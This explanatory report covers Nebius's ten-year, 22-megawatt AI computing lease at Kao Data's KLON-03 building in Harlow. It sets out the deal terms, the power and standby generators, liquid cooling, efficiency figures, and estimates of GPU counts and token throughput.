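# Nebius's 22-megawatt AI deployment at Kao Data's Harlow campus

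## What did Nebius and Kao Data agree?

On 8 June 2026 Kao Data, a British data centre operator, announced that Nebius had signed a ten-year agreement for 22 megawatts (MW) of capacity at its campus in Harlow, a town in Essex north-east of London. Nebius is an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam. Such companies, also called neoclouds, rent out computing on AI chips without the broad range of services that Amazon, Microsoft or Google offer. The computers are going into KLON-03, the campus's third data centre building, which Kao Data has equipped to cool chips with liquid.

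Nebius will run two products from Harlow, according to Kao Data's release (2026). The first, Nebius AI Cloud, rents customers machines and the software to build and run AI models on them. The second, Nebius Token Factory, is a managed service for open AI models, which anyone can download. Customers send requests and Nebius runs the model for them. Kao Data says only that "part of the capacity" is for Token Factory. The deployment is part of a £1.7 billion UK investment programme that Nebius announced the same morning.

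### Who supplies what

The arrangement is a form of colocation, in which one company supplies the building, power and cooling and the customer installs its own computers. At Harlow, Kao Data provides the halls, the grid connection, the standby generators, and the chillers and pipes that carry heat away. Nebius brings servers built around Nvidia chips, the network between them, and the software it uses to sell computing power to its own customers. Spencer Lamb, Kao Data's chief executive, described the same split in Data Centre Magazine's *The Data Centre Interview* (2026), saying that Nebius operates the chips and "runs an orchestration layer on top of that hardware", which is software that assigns incoming jobs to machines.

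Suppose a British insurer wants to use an open model to summarise claims. It sends the text of a claim to Token Factory, where Nebius's software passes it to a machine with the right model loaded. The machine generates a summary and returns it, usually within seconds. Nebius bills the insurer by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. Kao Data's only role is to supply power and cooling, for which Nebius pays it rent. Nebius replaces any chips that fail, while Kao Data has to fix any failed chillers. Colocation contracts commonly require the landlord to compensate the tenant if power or cooling is out for too long.

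The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers designed them to draw images, which requires many small calculations at once. Modern AI models need similar arithmetic, and most now train and run on GPUs made by Nvidia. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so operators wire many together. At its data centre in Finland, for example, Nebius runs a system in which 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs work as a single machine. Packing chips that tightly concentrates the heat, so the building's cooling matters a lot to a tenant like Nebius.

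AI companies use GPUs for training and inference. Training makes an AI model from data, and may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, as in the insurer's case. Nebius and Kao Data have mostly talked about inference at Harlow. Andrey Korolenko, Nebius's chief product and infrastructure officer, spoke in the release of "dedicated capacity to support inference workloads", and Lamb told the magazine that Nebius would sell inference to large enterprises. But Nebius could also rent out the same machines for training, and Kao Data's release describes the AI Cloud platform as covering everything from training to finished products.

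Demand for inference has grown partly because of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. 董 reported in *AI Agent时代的云基础设施是怎样的* how Nebius's co-founder Roman Chernin explained this at a company event in 2026. An ordinary request goes to the model once, while an agent plans, calls a model or a tool, looks at the result and tries again until it has finished, so one task can set off a long chain of requests. A customer with agents therefore buys far more inference than a customer with a simple chatbot.

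Nebius is leasing space at Harlow, although it builds its own data centres elsewhere. BeBeez's *Nebius signs 22MW capacity agreement with Kao Data in the UK* (2026), a repost of a report by the trade outlet Data Center Dynamics, lists its sites. Nebius owns a data centre at Mäntsälä in Finland and is developing large ones in Missouri, Pennsylvania and northern France. It leases, or is about to lease, space from other operators in London, Paris, Iceland, Israel, New Jersey and Kansas City, among other places. Leasing mainly saves time, though it makes Nebius dependent on the landlord's schedule. Kao Data's second Harlow building took from March 2022 to late 2023 to construct, on a campus that already had power and permissions, and a newcomer starting with an empty field would wait longer.

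### Why the contract counts megawatts

The deal specifies 22 MW of power, but neither the number of computers nor how fast they calculate. A megawatt is a million watts, a rate of using electricity; 22 MW would run about 7,300 three-kilowatt kettles at once. Data centre operators use this unit because power is what they sell. Practically all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the same figure determines the size of the cables, transformers, standby generators and cooling plant. An operator can promise to deliver that much power and remove that much heat, but not to provide a particular amount of computing, because the tenant chooses the chips.

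Chips are also replaced more often than buildings. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026) reported in November that Nebius's forecasts spread the cost of its computing hardware over five years. A ten-year agreement covers two such periods, so Nebius may well replace every GPU at Harlow at least once before the agreement ends. The new chips will do much more work per watt, but Kao Data will still have to supply 22 MW. Nebius also measures its own business by the megawatt, and ServerNews quoted its figure for the yearly value of new contracts per megawatt.

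Data centre operators normally quote IT load, which is the power the computers draw, excluding cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. The 22 MW is very probably an IT load too, although Kao Data did not specify this in its release. If it is, the whole building will draw more than 22 MW when full. The 22 MW is also a maximum. A tenant fills the halls it reserves in stages, and even full halls rarely draw their maximum around the clock.

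Harlow is a mid-sized site for Nebius. The company's chief executive, Arkady Volozh, said at the same 2026 event that it was running more than 200 MW and aimed for between 800 MW and 1 GW by the end of the year, 董 reported. Harlow would add about a tenth to Nebius's running capacity at the time and make up two or three per cent of the year-end target. The proportions are very different for Kao Data, as the history of the campus shows.

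### The two companies

Until 2024, Nebius was Yandex N.V., the Dutch holding company that owned Russia's largest search engine. Nasdaq, the New York stock exchange on which Yandex traded, suspended trading in its shares after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In July 2024 the holding company completed the sale of its Russian businesses to a group of Russian investors. It kept some operations outside Russia, including the Finnish data centre and a team of cloud engineers, renamed itself Nebius Group, and returned to trading on Nasdaq that October. Volozh, who co-founded Yandex, runs the company. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Nebius (2025) described itself as an AI infrastructure company based in Amsterdam. In November 2025 it started offering Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs from a data centre near London that belongs to another operator, Ark.

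Kao Data is smaller and operates only in Britain. It was founded in the mid-2010s to develop the Harlow campus, and it later added data centres in Slough and at Northolt in west London. It specialises in what it calls advanced computing, which means hosting tenants whose machines are packed more densely and run hotter than those in an ordinary office server room. In March 2026 it bought an undeveloped site at Park Royal, also in west London, and it plans another data centre in Greater Manchester and more buildings at Harlow.

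Infratil (2026), a New Zealand infrastructure investor that owns part of Kao Data, reported the Park Royal purchase in a statement dated 26 May. The same statement includes what seems to be the first public mention of the Harlow deal. Infratil told its shareholders that Kao Data had secured a ten-year agreement for 22 MW with "an international neocloud provider". It did not name the provider, but the size and term match the Nebius contract exactly, and Kao Data announced no other deal like it that spring. So the two companies had an agreement at least 13 days before they announced it.

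Data Centre Magazine reported that Lamb became Kao Data's chief executive at about the same time, in late May 2026, after six years at the company and a career on the commercial side of the industry. Given the date of Infratil's statement, most of the negotiation must have taken place before he took over, so he inherited a signed or nearly signed contract that he then had to carry out.

### From a fibre-optics laboratory to KLON-03

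Kao Data is named after Charles Kao, an engineer who worked in the 1960s at Standard Telecommunication Laboratories' research centre, on the site where the campus now stands. In 1966 he and his colleague George Hockham argued that glass fibres lost so much light over distance because of impurities in the glass, and that purer fibres could carry telephone and data traffic for kilometres. They were right, and Kao shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in Physics for the work.

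Kao Data opened the campus in 2018 and originally planned four buildings of 10 MW each, according to BeBeez. It has finished two of these, KLON-01 and KLON-02. KLON-01 houses Nvidia's Cambridge-1 supercomputer, so the campus hosted dense AI hardware well before Nebius arrived. Kao Data announced KLON-03 in March 2025 and revealed plans for two more buildings in September 2025, which would bring the campus to five.

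By then Kao Data had already enlarged the third building, announcing it at 17.6 MW instead of the originally planned 10. The Nebius agreement is for 22 MW, a quarter more than that. Lamb's account in Data Centre Magazine explains most of the difference. Kao Data reconfigured KLON-03 to bring liquid directly to the chips and, in his words, "doubled its capacity relative to the first two buildings". He presumably meant double the capacity of either one, or about 20 MW, since double the pair would be 40. The June release gives no new rating for the building, so it is unclear whether Nebius is taking all of KLON-03 or nearly all of it. Nebius has reserved more power than KLON-01 and KLON-02 offer together, and at full load it will use slightly more than half of the campus's capacity.

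### How far the work has got

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kao Data announces KLON-03. A permit application from the same month puts completion in the fourth quarter of 2026. |
| 26 May 2026 | Infratil reports a ten-year, 22 MW agreement with an unnamed AI cloud company. |
| 8 June 2026 | Kao Data names Nebius as the tenant. |
| August 2026 | Lamb tells Data Centre Magazine that Nebius is installing its hardware. |
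| November 2026 | Nebius reports delays at some of the data centres it leases, without mentioning Harlow, according to ServerNews. |
| 2027 | Nebius expects its three new UK deployments, Harlow among them, to reach their full 65 MW. |

Lamb's remark in August is the latest direct evidence about the building. It is consistent with completion late in the year, because operators often hand over a data centre hall by hall, and a tenant can install racks in the first hall while contractors are still working on the last. However, Lamb was speaking for the landlord in a friendly interview, and did not say how many machines had arrived.

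As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced that customers can run work at Harlow. The results that Nebius published in November don't settle whether they can. Nebius said that four more sites had begun to earn revenue during the third quarter, and Harlow could be one of them, although that would be quick after an August installation. It also said that some of the capacity it leases from other operators had slipped into the first half of 2027. The only example in the ServerNews account is the later phases of Nebius's New Jersey project. KLON-03 is also leased, so it might be delayed too, but there is no evidence that it is. Most likely, the building will be complete or nearly complete at the end of 2026, with some of its GPUs in place, and won't reach the full 22 MW until 2027 or later.

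The Harlow deal can be confused with a separate agreement, also for 22 MW, that Nebius announced in August 2026 with the Estonian operator Greenergy Data Centers at Hüüru, west of Tallinn. ServerNews' *Nebius наращивает мощности в Европе, строя и арендуя дата-центры* (2026) covers both deals, but the expected 2026 start it reports is for the first phase at Hüüru, not for Harlow.

### What the companies have not disclosed

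Commercial leases are private documents, and Kao Data and Nebius have published no more of this one than most companies would. Several of the missing terms bear on what the deployment is worth to anyone else:

- The rent. Neither the yearly payment nor the total over ten years is public. The £1.7 billion is Nebius's figure for its whole UK programme, and it would be a mistake to read it as the value of this contract.
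- The chip model. Lamb said only that the machines are Nvidia GPUs. Nebius installed Blackwell Ultra chips near London in 2025, but it may have chosen something newer for Harlow, and the number of GPUs that fit into 22 MW depends heavily on which.
- The start date. Without it the end date is unknown as well. Ten years from the announcement would be June 2036, but colocation terms often run from the day the landlord hands over the halls, and with a staged handover each hall may have its own clock.
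- Renewal and exit. Kao Data has not said whether Nebius may extend the term, hand the space to another company or leave early, or what it would owe if it did. The remedies for late delivery are equally private.
- The division between the two products. A hall given over to Token Factory serves companies that send requests to ready-made models, whereas a hall of AI Cloud machines could also serve a laboratory that wants to train its own.
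- The academic users. Kao Data opened its release with a promise to support the UK's academic and research communities, but it named no university, institute or research council that had reserved time on the machines.

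## How does the building power and cool 22 megawatts of AI computers?

KLON-03 has three floors. According to the *Environmental Noise Impact Assessment* (2025), a study of the campus by the engineering consultancy Sweco, the main electrical and cooling equipment is on the ground floor and the computers are on the two floors above. More equipment stands outdoors along three sides of the building, with the standby generators at the back. Electricity from the grid goes up to the computers, where the chips turn it into heat, and pipes carry most of that heat outside.

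### From the grid to the chip

Kao Data buys its grid connection at Harlow from UK Power Networks, which runs the local electricity network in the east of England. The consultancy HDR's *Non-Technical Summary* (2025), written for Kao Data's environmental permit application, describes three 33,000-volt (33 kV) feeds, labelled A, B and C. They link the network at Harlow West to a substation on the campus that serves only Kao Data. The high voltage keeps the current manageable. At 33 kV, 22 MW requires about 385 amps in each of three conductors. At 400 volts, the usual supply for large equipment in British buildings, it would require about 32,000 amps in each, so operators lower the voltage as close to the computers as they can.

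Feeds A and B continue from the substation to every building on the campus, and HDR says either can support the full load. Each server rack usually draws half its power from A and half from B. If A fails, B immediately supplies the other half, so each side must be able to carry the full load. HDR doesn't explain the third feed, which is presumably a reserve. Its statement also dates from March 2025, when KLON-03, the third building, was still a 17.6 MW project, so it doesn't show that either feed can carry the campus with 22 MW in that building.

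Inside the building, transformers reduce the voltage to a few hundred volts, and heavy metal bars distribute the power to the racks. Baxtel's *Kao Data*, a directory entry, lists such overhead bars in KLON-01. Power supplies in the rack then convert the current from alternating to direct, typically at around 50 volts, and small converters beside each GPU reduce the voltage to about one volt. A chip that uses 1,000 watts at one volt takes 1,000 amps, so the last converter has to sit within centimetres of it. Every conversion loses a little energy as heat, which the cooling system also has to remove.

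HDR's summary puts the grid's reliability at 99.999981 per cent for 2022/23, or about six seconds without power in a year. HDR's *Environmental Risk Assessment* (2025) quotes National Grid's figure for the same year, 99.999997 per cent, or about one second. National Grid's figure covers the high-voltage national network, so a severed 33 kV cable in Harlow would barely affect it. Kao Data's second feed helps protect the site against that kind of local fault.

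### When the grid fails

A data centre can't tolerate even a short gap in its power supply. techUK's *Data Centre FAQ* (2022), a draft of Environment Agency guidance for the industry, lists several grid connections, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and standby generators as the usual safeguards. The UPS is normally a bank of batteries. It takes over within milliseconds and powers the computers while the diesel engines start, reach speed and synchronise with one another, which takes a few minutes at most.

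KLON-03's design has 11 generators, each able to produce 3.2 MW of electricity. HDR describes the arrangement as N+2, where N is the number of generators needed for the building's maximum load and the other two are spare. N is therefore nine:

9 × 3.2 MW = 28.8 MW

The building's 28.8 MW is 1.31 times the computers' 22 MW. If the computers draw the full 22 MW, about 6.8 MW remains for chillers, pumps, fans, lighting and electrical losses. The building still has all 28.8 MW if two generators fail, or if one fails while another is down for maintenance. KLON-01 and KLON-02 have smaller generators of 1.8 MW each and only one spare per building. In a power cut, all 25 generators on the campus start together, and any that aren't needed then shut down.

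Each KLON-03 generator stands on its own fuel tank, which holds 47,939 litres when full to the brim. HDR gives the planned endurance as 48 hours at full load. Harlow Operations Limited's *Thermal capacity*, a schedule from Kao Data's operating company, lists the maximum fuel use of one generator as 818 litres an hour. At that rate, 48 hours takes about 39,300 litres, and a brimful tank would last more than 58 hours. The extra capacity is useful because operators don't fill tanks to the brim and engines can't draw the last of the fuel. The generators can burn diesel or hydrotreated vegetable oil (HVO), a diesel substitute with a few per cent less energy per litre.

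The 11 tanks hold about 527,000 litres in total, but the generators can't share it. Only KLON-01 has pipes that let fuel flow between tanks, according to the *Notice of variation and consolidation with introductory note*, the permit that the Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, issued in June 2026. If nine generators ran at full power until their tanks were empty, only the two spares could use the fuel left in their own tanks. Running all 11 at about 82 per cent of their rating would make all the fuel usable. Each engine would burn less, the tanks would empty at the same rate, and completely full tanks would last nearly three days. A delivery would be slow in either case, because the driver would have to fill each tank at its own filling point.

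### Why air is no longer enough

When Kao Data (2025) announced KLON-03, it said the halls would take racks, which are cabinets about the size of a tall fridge, of up to 130 kilowatts (kW) each. About 170 racks at that maximum would use the whole 22 MW. A real hall would have more racks than that, because network and storage equipment draws less, but it would still use far more power per rack than KLON-02. TelecomTalk's *Kao Data Second Harlow Data Centre Becomes Operational* gives KLON-02 a capacity of 10 MW and room for up to 1,800 racks, which is under 6 kW each if every position is in use.

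The flow of coolant a rack needs depends on how much heat the coolant can hold and how much warmer it gets on the way through:

heat removed per second = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Warming one kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4.19 kilojoules. Carrying away 130 kW with a 10-degree rise therefore takes 130 ÷ (4.19 × 10), or 3.1 kilograms of water a second. That is 3.1 litres, which a pipe a few centimetres across can carry. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree takes only about 1.2 kilojoules, so removing the same heat with the same temperature rise takes 130 ÷ (1.2 × 10), or about 11 cubic metres of air a second.

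The front of a rack has an area of roughly 1.3 square metres, so 11 cubic metres of air a second must pass through it at about 8 metres a second, or 30 kilometres an hour, and faster in the narrow gaps between components. Letting the air warm by 20 degrees would halve the flow needed, but the chips at the back of the server would then sit in hotter air, and they are already close to their limits. Doubling the flow through the same equipment takes about eight times the fan power. Most designers turn to liquid cooling somewhere between 30 and 60 kW a rack.

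### From the cold plate to the open air

In direct-to-chip cooling, a metal block called a cold plate sits on top of each GPU, with a thin layer of heat-conducting paste between them. Coolant, usually treated water or a mixture of water and glycol, runs through fine channels inside the plate and absorbs heat without touching the electronics. Hoses connect each server to two vertical pipes in the rack, one bringing cool liquid and the other taking warm liquid away. The hose couplings seal themselves when a technician pulls a server out.

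The warm liquid goes to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps, filters and a heat exchanger. In the heat exchanger it flows past the building's water, separated by thin metal plates that let heat through but keep the liquids from mixing. Operators keep the circuits apart because the channels in a cold plate are narrow enough for a little rust or algae to block them, and a small circuit is much easier to keep clean than hundreds of metres of building pipework. The separation also limits how much liquid can escape if a hose bursts above a row of servers.

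Kao Data's building circuit carries water to chillers, which work like refrigerators. In a chiller, the water heats a refrigerant until it boils, and the cooled water returns to the halls. A compressor squeezes the refrigerant vapour, making it hotter than the outside air. Fans then blow air across coils containing the hot vapour, which condenses and releases its heat. The compressor allows the system to release heat outdoors even when the outside air is warmer than the water.

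Chilling the water also uses a lot of electricity. A large chiller might move four or five units of heat for each unit of electricity, so removing 22 MW would take between 4.4 and 5.5 MW. That fits within the 6.8 MW that nine generators leave over, with 1.3 to 2.4 MW for everything else. On a hot afternoon, a chiller producing very cold water may move only three units, and the compressors alone would then need 7.3 MW, more than the generators have spare. Kao Data has probably designed for warmer water, though it hasn't published the temperatures. Chips with cold plates can run on water at 30 degrees or more. For much of the year, the air in Essex is cool enough to bring water down to that temperature without the compressors, if the chillers have the extra coils this requires.

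Liquid-cooled racks still need some air cooling. GSMA's *KDDI*, a mobile industry case study of a Japanese telecoms company's AI data centre, says that in one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, coolant flows through plates on the GPUs while air cools other parts, such as the circuit boards. If air removed 15 per cent of the heat at Harlow, a plausible share for equipment of this kind, that would be 3.3 MW, about a third of KLON-02's rated capacity. KLON-03's original design handles this heat with hot aisle containment. Racks stand in rows, back to back, with walls and a roof around the aisle between them. The hot exhaust collects there and goes straight to the cooling units without mixing with the cool air that the servers take in.

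The same case study reports that the system uses about 60 per cent less cooling power than traditional air cooling. KDDI's figure applies to its own building and depends heavily on what "traditional" means. Kao Data would probably save less relative to its own older halls, which used unusually little power for cooling. NAFEMS's *How Kao Data used digital twin technology to build UK’s first free-cooled* reports that the company built KLON-01 to run without mechanical refrigeration. It used indirect evaporative cooling, in which outside air, chilled by evaporating water when necessary, cools the air from the halls through a heat exchanger. Baxtel's entry adds that some of KLON-01's suites now have supplementary refrigeration. In KLON-03, Kao Data has gone back to using compressors for refrigeration, in exchange for much denser racks and, depending on the type of chiller, lower water use.

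Liquid cooling also leaves less time to respond to a power cut. A hall of air-cooled servers warms up over several minutes, whereas a GPU on a cold plate starts to overheat within seconds if the coolant stops. The pumps therefore need battery backup along with the computers. Chillers may take several minutes to restart once the generators are running, and an operator can cover that gap with a tank of cold water. The tank would have to hold about 160 cubic metres to absorb 22 MW for five minutes with a 10-degree rise. Kao Data hasn't said whether KLON-03 has one.

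### How much power the cooling takes

The standard measure of this extra consumption is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. At 1.3, the building uses another 30 units of electricity for every 100 its computers use.

Kao Data has published several quite different values. Its *Sustainability & ESG* page advertises a PUE "as low as 1.2" with a contractual guarantee. Kao Data's *Environment, Social and Governance Report 2024-25* (2026) gives the average it actually achieved across its sites, 1.53. The report sets this beside a target of 1.3 for new data centres running at full capacity in cool climates, which comes from the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, an industry agreement that Kao Data signed in 2021. Applied to 22 MW of computers, the values give very different buildings:

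| PUE | What the figure represents | Total power | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Lowest level that Kao Data advertises | 26.4 MW | 4.4 MW |
| 1.3 | Industry pact's target for new sites | 28.6 MW | 6.6 MW |
| 1.31 | Most that nine KLON-03 generators can supply | 28.8 MW | 6.8 MW |
| 1.53 | Kao Data's average across its sites in 2024-25 | 33.7 MW | 11.7 MW |

The average of 1.53 is a poor guide to KLON-03. It includes older sites, and a half-empty data centre scores badly because much of its plant runs regardless of how many servers are installed. Kao Data expects the average to improve as newer buildings open. A full, liquid-cooled KLON-03 should come in well under 1.53, and nine generators can power it only if it does.

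PUE is normally averaged over a year, but the generators have to meet demand in the hottest hour. A building that averages 1.3 will exceed that in a July heatwave, when the chillers are working hardest. So to keep two generators spare at full load all year, KLON-03 would need an annual PUE comfortably below 1.3. If the overhead exceeded the limit for an afternoon, a tenth generator would cover it, leaving one spare instead of two.

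Comparing the PUE of air and liquid cooling can also mislead, because the fans inside a server count as part of the computers' load. Suppose a group of servers draws 100 kW, including 8 kW for fans, and the building adds 20 kW, giving a PUE of 1.2. If cold plates replace the fans and the building still adds 20 kW, the servers draw 92 kW and the PUE rises to 1.22, although total consumption has fallen from 120 to 112 kW.

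### How 17.6 MW became 22

The original 17.6 MW design had "hybrid" cooling, which would let customers install liquid-cooled racks beside air-cooled ones in the same hall. This made sense for a landlord that didn't yet have a tenant, since some customers would want GPUs and others conventional servers.

Nebius took 22 MW for AI hardware, which removed most of the need for that flexibility. Lamb told Data Centre Magazine that the design behind KLON-03's doubled capacity, with liquid cooling from a chiller-based system, had "been in place for some time", so Kao Data may have settled on it before Nebius signed. Construction was already under way in March 2025, and Lamb didn't say what the builders had to change. Fitting more computing into the same floors normally requires larger transformers, more batteries and much more pipework.

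The number of generators seems not to have changed. Sweco listed 11 generators of 3.2 MW each for KLON-03 in February 2025, a month before Kao Data announced the building, and HDR listed the same 11 in March. The operator confirmed its generator capacities in January 2026, according to the Environment Agency's log. The permit of 3 June, five days before the Nebius announcement, also lists 11 generators of that rating. The increase to 22 MW probably needed no more standby power, though neither Kao Data nor the agency has said so.

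The original design appears to have had plenty of spare capacity. With 17.6 MW of computers, nine generators would have left 11.2 MW for cooling and everything else, an overhead of 64 per cent. Kao Data's average PUE of 1.53 implies an overhead of only 53 per cent. The engineers may have been allowing for a hall full of air-cooled servers in a heatwave, or they may have expected the building to grow. Going to 22 MW uses most of the spare capacity, so any further increase would probably require either another generator, and with it another change to the permit, or a cut in the cooling overhead.

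### Does 22 MW mean the computers alone?

All these calculations treat the 22 MW as IT load. Kao Data did not specify this in June, but there is decent evidence for it. Lamb told Data Centre Magazine about "22MW of Nvidia GPUs", which would be an odd way to describe a total that included chillers. Kao Data also measures its whole portfolio in megawatts of IT load in its sustainability report. Data Center Map's *Kao Data Harlow Campus* lists an IT load of 40 MW for the original four-building plan.

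Kao Data has permission for 11 generators, which also suggests that the whole building can draw more than 22 MW. Seven generators could carry 22 MW, and two spares would make nine. This is only supporting evidence, because the company chose 11 before the redesign and may have been cautious.

The contract's 22 MW may include cooling as well as computers. It is exactly 1.25 times the original 17.6 MW, and a PUE of 1.25 would be quite ordinary for a new building, so the computers may always have been going to draw 17.6 MW. Kao Data's headline capacities may also be imprecise. KLON-02's final design has seven 1.8 MW generators, one of them spare, so six have to carry the building. They produce 10.8 MW, which leaves hardly any room for cooling if the IT load really is 10 MW. At a PUE of 1.2, they could support only about 9 MW of computers.

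The 22 MW figure still more likely refers to IT load, mainly because of Lamb's remark and how Kao Data counts the rest of its portfolio. If that's wrong, Nebius has about 17.6 MW for its computers at Harlow, a fifth less than the announcement implies.

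## How much computing can 22 megawatts run?

If Nebius fills KLON-03 with Blackwell Ultra, the Nvidia chip it uses at its first UK site, 22 MW is enough for about 10,000 GPUs. Running a large open model at realistic levels of use, those GPUs could generate roughly 18 to 35 million tokens a second. The token figure is much less certain than the GPU figure because it depends on the model, how quickly customers want answers and how busy the machines are.

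Neither company has named the chip for Harlow. Nebius (2026) said on 8 June that its three new UK sites would get "the latest generations" of Nvidia's technology. That could mean Blackwell Ultra or its successor, Vera Rubin, which Nvidia has been bringing into full production.

### From megawatts to GPUs

Nvidia's flagship system in both generations is a rack of 72 GPUs. At KLON-03's published limit of 130 kW a rack, 22 MW would power 169 of them:

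169 racks × 72 GPUs = about 12,200 GPUs

This figure is too high because network switches, storage and the ordinary servers that manage the work also need power. Setting aside 15 per cent for them leaves 18.7 MW, enough for about 10,300 GPUs.

The 15 per cent is an assumption and may be slightly cautious. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (Yang, 2025) gives a power budget for a cluster of 9,216 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The GPU racks take 17.6 MW and all the other racks take 2 MW, about a tenth of the total. Scaled up to 22 MW, that budget also gives about 10,300 GPUs. Yang lists a higher total of 21.2 MW for the same cluster, apparently to allow for short peaks. An operator who planned for those peaks would fit about 9,600 GPUs.

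In Yang's budget, each GPU rack draws 137.5 kW, above KLON-03's limit of 130 kW per rack. Lenovo, which sells the Blackwell Ultra rack, rates it at 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW, so it also exceeds the limit. But that limit comes from the original 17.6 MW design, and Kao Data has probably raised it since. Nebius could also cap the chips' power slightly, which would slow them somewhat.

The research firm SemiAnalysis counts power per GPU instead of per rack. Its *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.12 kW per GPU, including a share of the supporting equipment and cooling, so 22 MW would run about 10,400 GPUs. All these estimates depend on the same Nvidia hardware specifications, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, 10,000 GPUs is a reasonable round estimate. It falls to about 8,000 if the contract's 22 MW includes cooling and the computers get only 17.6 MW.

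### If the chips are Vera Rubin

A Rubin GPU is faster than a Blackwell Ultra and can draw far more power. Nvidia's power-planning guide gives 227 kW for a 72-GPU rack at its highest setting. With 15 per cent again set aside, 22 MW would run about 5,900 Rubin GPUs. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 MW for every 1,152 GPUs, or about 5,100 at Harlow, though the 5 MW may include cooling.

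Operators can also run the racks well below the maximum. In tests with the open model DeepSeek R1, Nvidia first reserved 136 kW for each Vera Rubin rack, then cut this to 101 kW by using software that moves unused power between racks. It reported no loss of output. By the same arithmetic, Harlow could run 9,900 Rubin GPUs at 136 kW a rack and 13,300 at 101 kW.

Nvidia's product page advertises 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100 MW site, a figure that also depends on the lower settings. That many GPUs would fill 556 racks, which at 227 kW each would need 126 MW, not counting cooling.

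KLON-03 may not be able to support Vera Rubin racks, even if their average power is low. Nvidia's guide advises operators to size the cables and cooling at each rack for the highest power setting, even if the racks rarely reach it. That setting is 227 kW, nearly twice KLON-03's published limit, and Kao Data hasn't said how much the reconfiguration raised that limit. Nebius was already installing hardware in August 2026. Blackwell Ultra therefore seems more likely, at least for the first halls. The estimates below assume 10,000 Blackwell Ultra chips unless they mention Rubin.

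### From GPUs to tokens

MLPerf Inference is an industry benchmark that measures how many tokens a system generates each second while running a given model to a set accuracy. Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists results from the September 2026 round. In one test, four Blackwell Ultra racks ran DeepSeek R1 with up to two seconds allowed for the first token of an answer and 80 milliseconds for each one after that. They generated 2,028,030 tokens a second:

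2,028,030 ÷ 288 GPUs = 7,042 tokens a second per GPU

7,042 × 10,000 GPUs = about 70 million tokens a second

Nebius can reach this speed on its own machines. Nebius's *MLPerf Inference v6.0* reports that in the previous round, one of its racks generated 575,580 tokens a second in the same kind of test, or about 8,000 per GPU. Scaling the estimate from a few racks to a whole building is also fairly safe, because different racks can serve different customers. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that four racks working together produced 99 per cent of four times one rack's output.

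Other models and time limits give very different totals for the same 10,000 GPUs:

| Model | Time allowed per token | Tokens a second per GPU | Total for 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 80 milliseconds | 16,118 | 161 million |
| gpt-oss 120B | 20 milliseconds | 9,296 | 93 million |
| DeepSeek R1 | No limit | 9,393 | 94 million |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 milliseconds | 7,042 | 70 million |
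| DeepSeek R1 | 15 milliseconds | 3,612 | 36 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 milliseconds | About 300 | 3 million |

The last row is calculated from SemiAnalysis figures, not MLPerf results. SemiAnalysis's *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* estimates that running DeepSeek V4 Pro on Blackwell Ultra racks costs $2.096 per million tokens when each user receives 200 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis also estimates that owning one of these GPUs costs a very large buyer $2.31 an hour. Dividing the hourly cost by the cost per million tokens gives 1.1 million tokens an hour per GPU, or about 300 a second. This is a rough figure for one software setup in July 2026, and later software may well do better.

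A larger model generally needs more calculation and memory traffic for each token. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B uses about 5 billion per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, and Kimi K3, another open model that customers might want in 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

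Faster responses reduce the total because they require each GPU to work on fewer answers at once. To write a token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can use one reading to advance many customers' answers. Larger groups therefore use the chip more efficiently, but each customer waits longer for the next token. At 80 milliseconds a token, 10,000 GPUs could serve up to 5.6 million simultaneous answers from DeepSeek R1, compared with about 540,000 at 15 milliseconds.

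A person chatting with a model gains little from the faster setting, since 80 milliseconds a token is already quicker than most people read. An AI agent doesn't have to wait for a person to read its output, so it finishes sooner when tokens come faster. Agents also send the model much longer inputs, such as the files of a software project, and processing these takes computing power that a count of generated tokens leaves out. A data centre serving coding agents would therefore generate far fewer tokens than these benchmarks suggest.

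Vera Rubin's advantage over Blackwell Ultra grows with the speed customers want. On DeepSeek R1, each Rubin GPU generated 2.3 times as many tokens as a Blackwell Ultra at 80 milliseconds per token, and 2.5 times as many at 15. The gain for a fixed 22 MW might be smaller because Rubin racks can draw more power. With 5,900 Rubin GPUs, Harlow would generate about 96 million tokens a second at 80 milliseconds per token, compared with 70 million with Blackwell Ultra. With 9,900 Rubin GPUs, it would generate about 160 million if the lower power setting didn't slow them.

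Nvidia has published a much larger figure from a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions. In its test, Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra when running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis, which designed the benchmark, has yet to review the result. The 160-token speed also probably suits Rubin unusually well. An older system near its top speed can serve very few users at once, so a newer system's lead can become enormous. Applying a factor of 30 to Harlow's whole output would therefore be a mistake.

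### How busy the machines would be

Benchmarks keep every GPU supplied with work, which a commercial service can't do all day. Large AI data centres typically draw an average of 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them. Nvidia's example power budget for a 100 MW site gives a similar figure. Cooling and other overhead use 20 MW, and another 20 MW is lost to inefficiency in the racks and to failures and restarts. That leaves 60 of the 80 MW supplied to the computers, or 75 per cent, for useful work.

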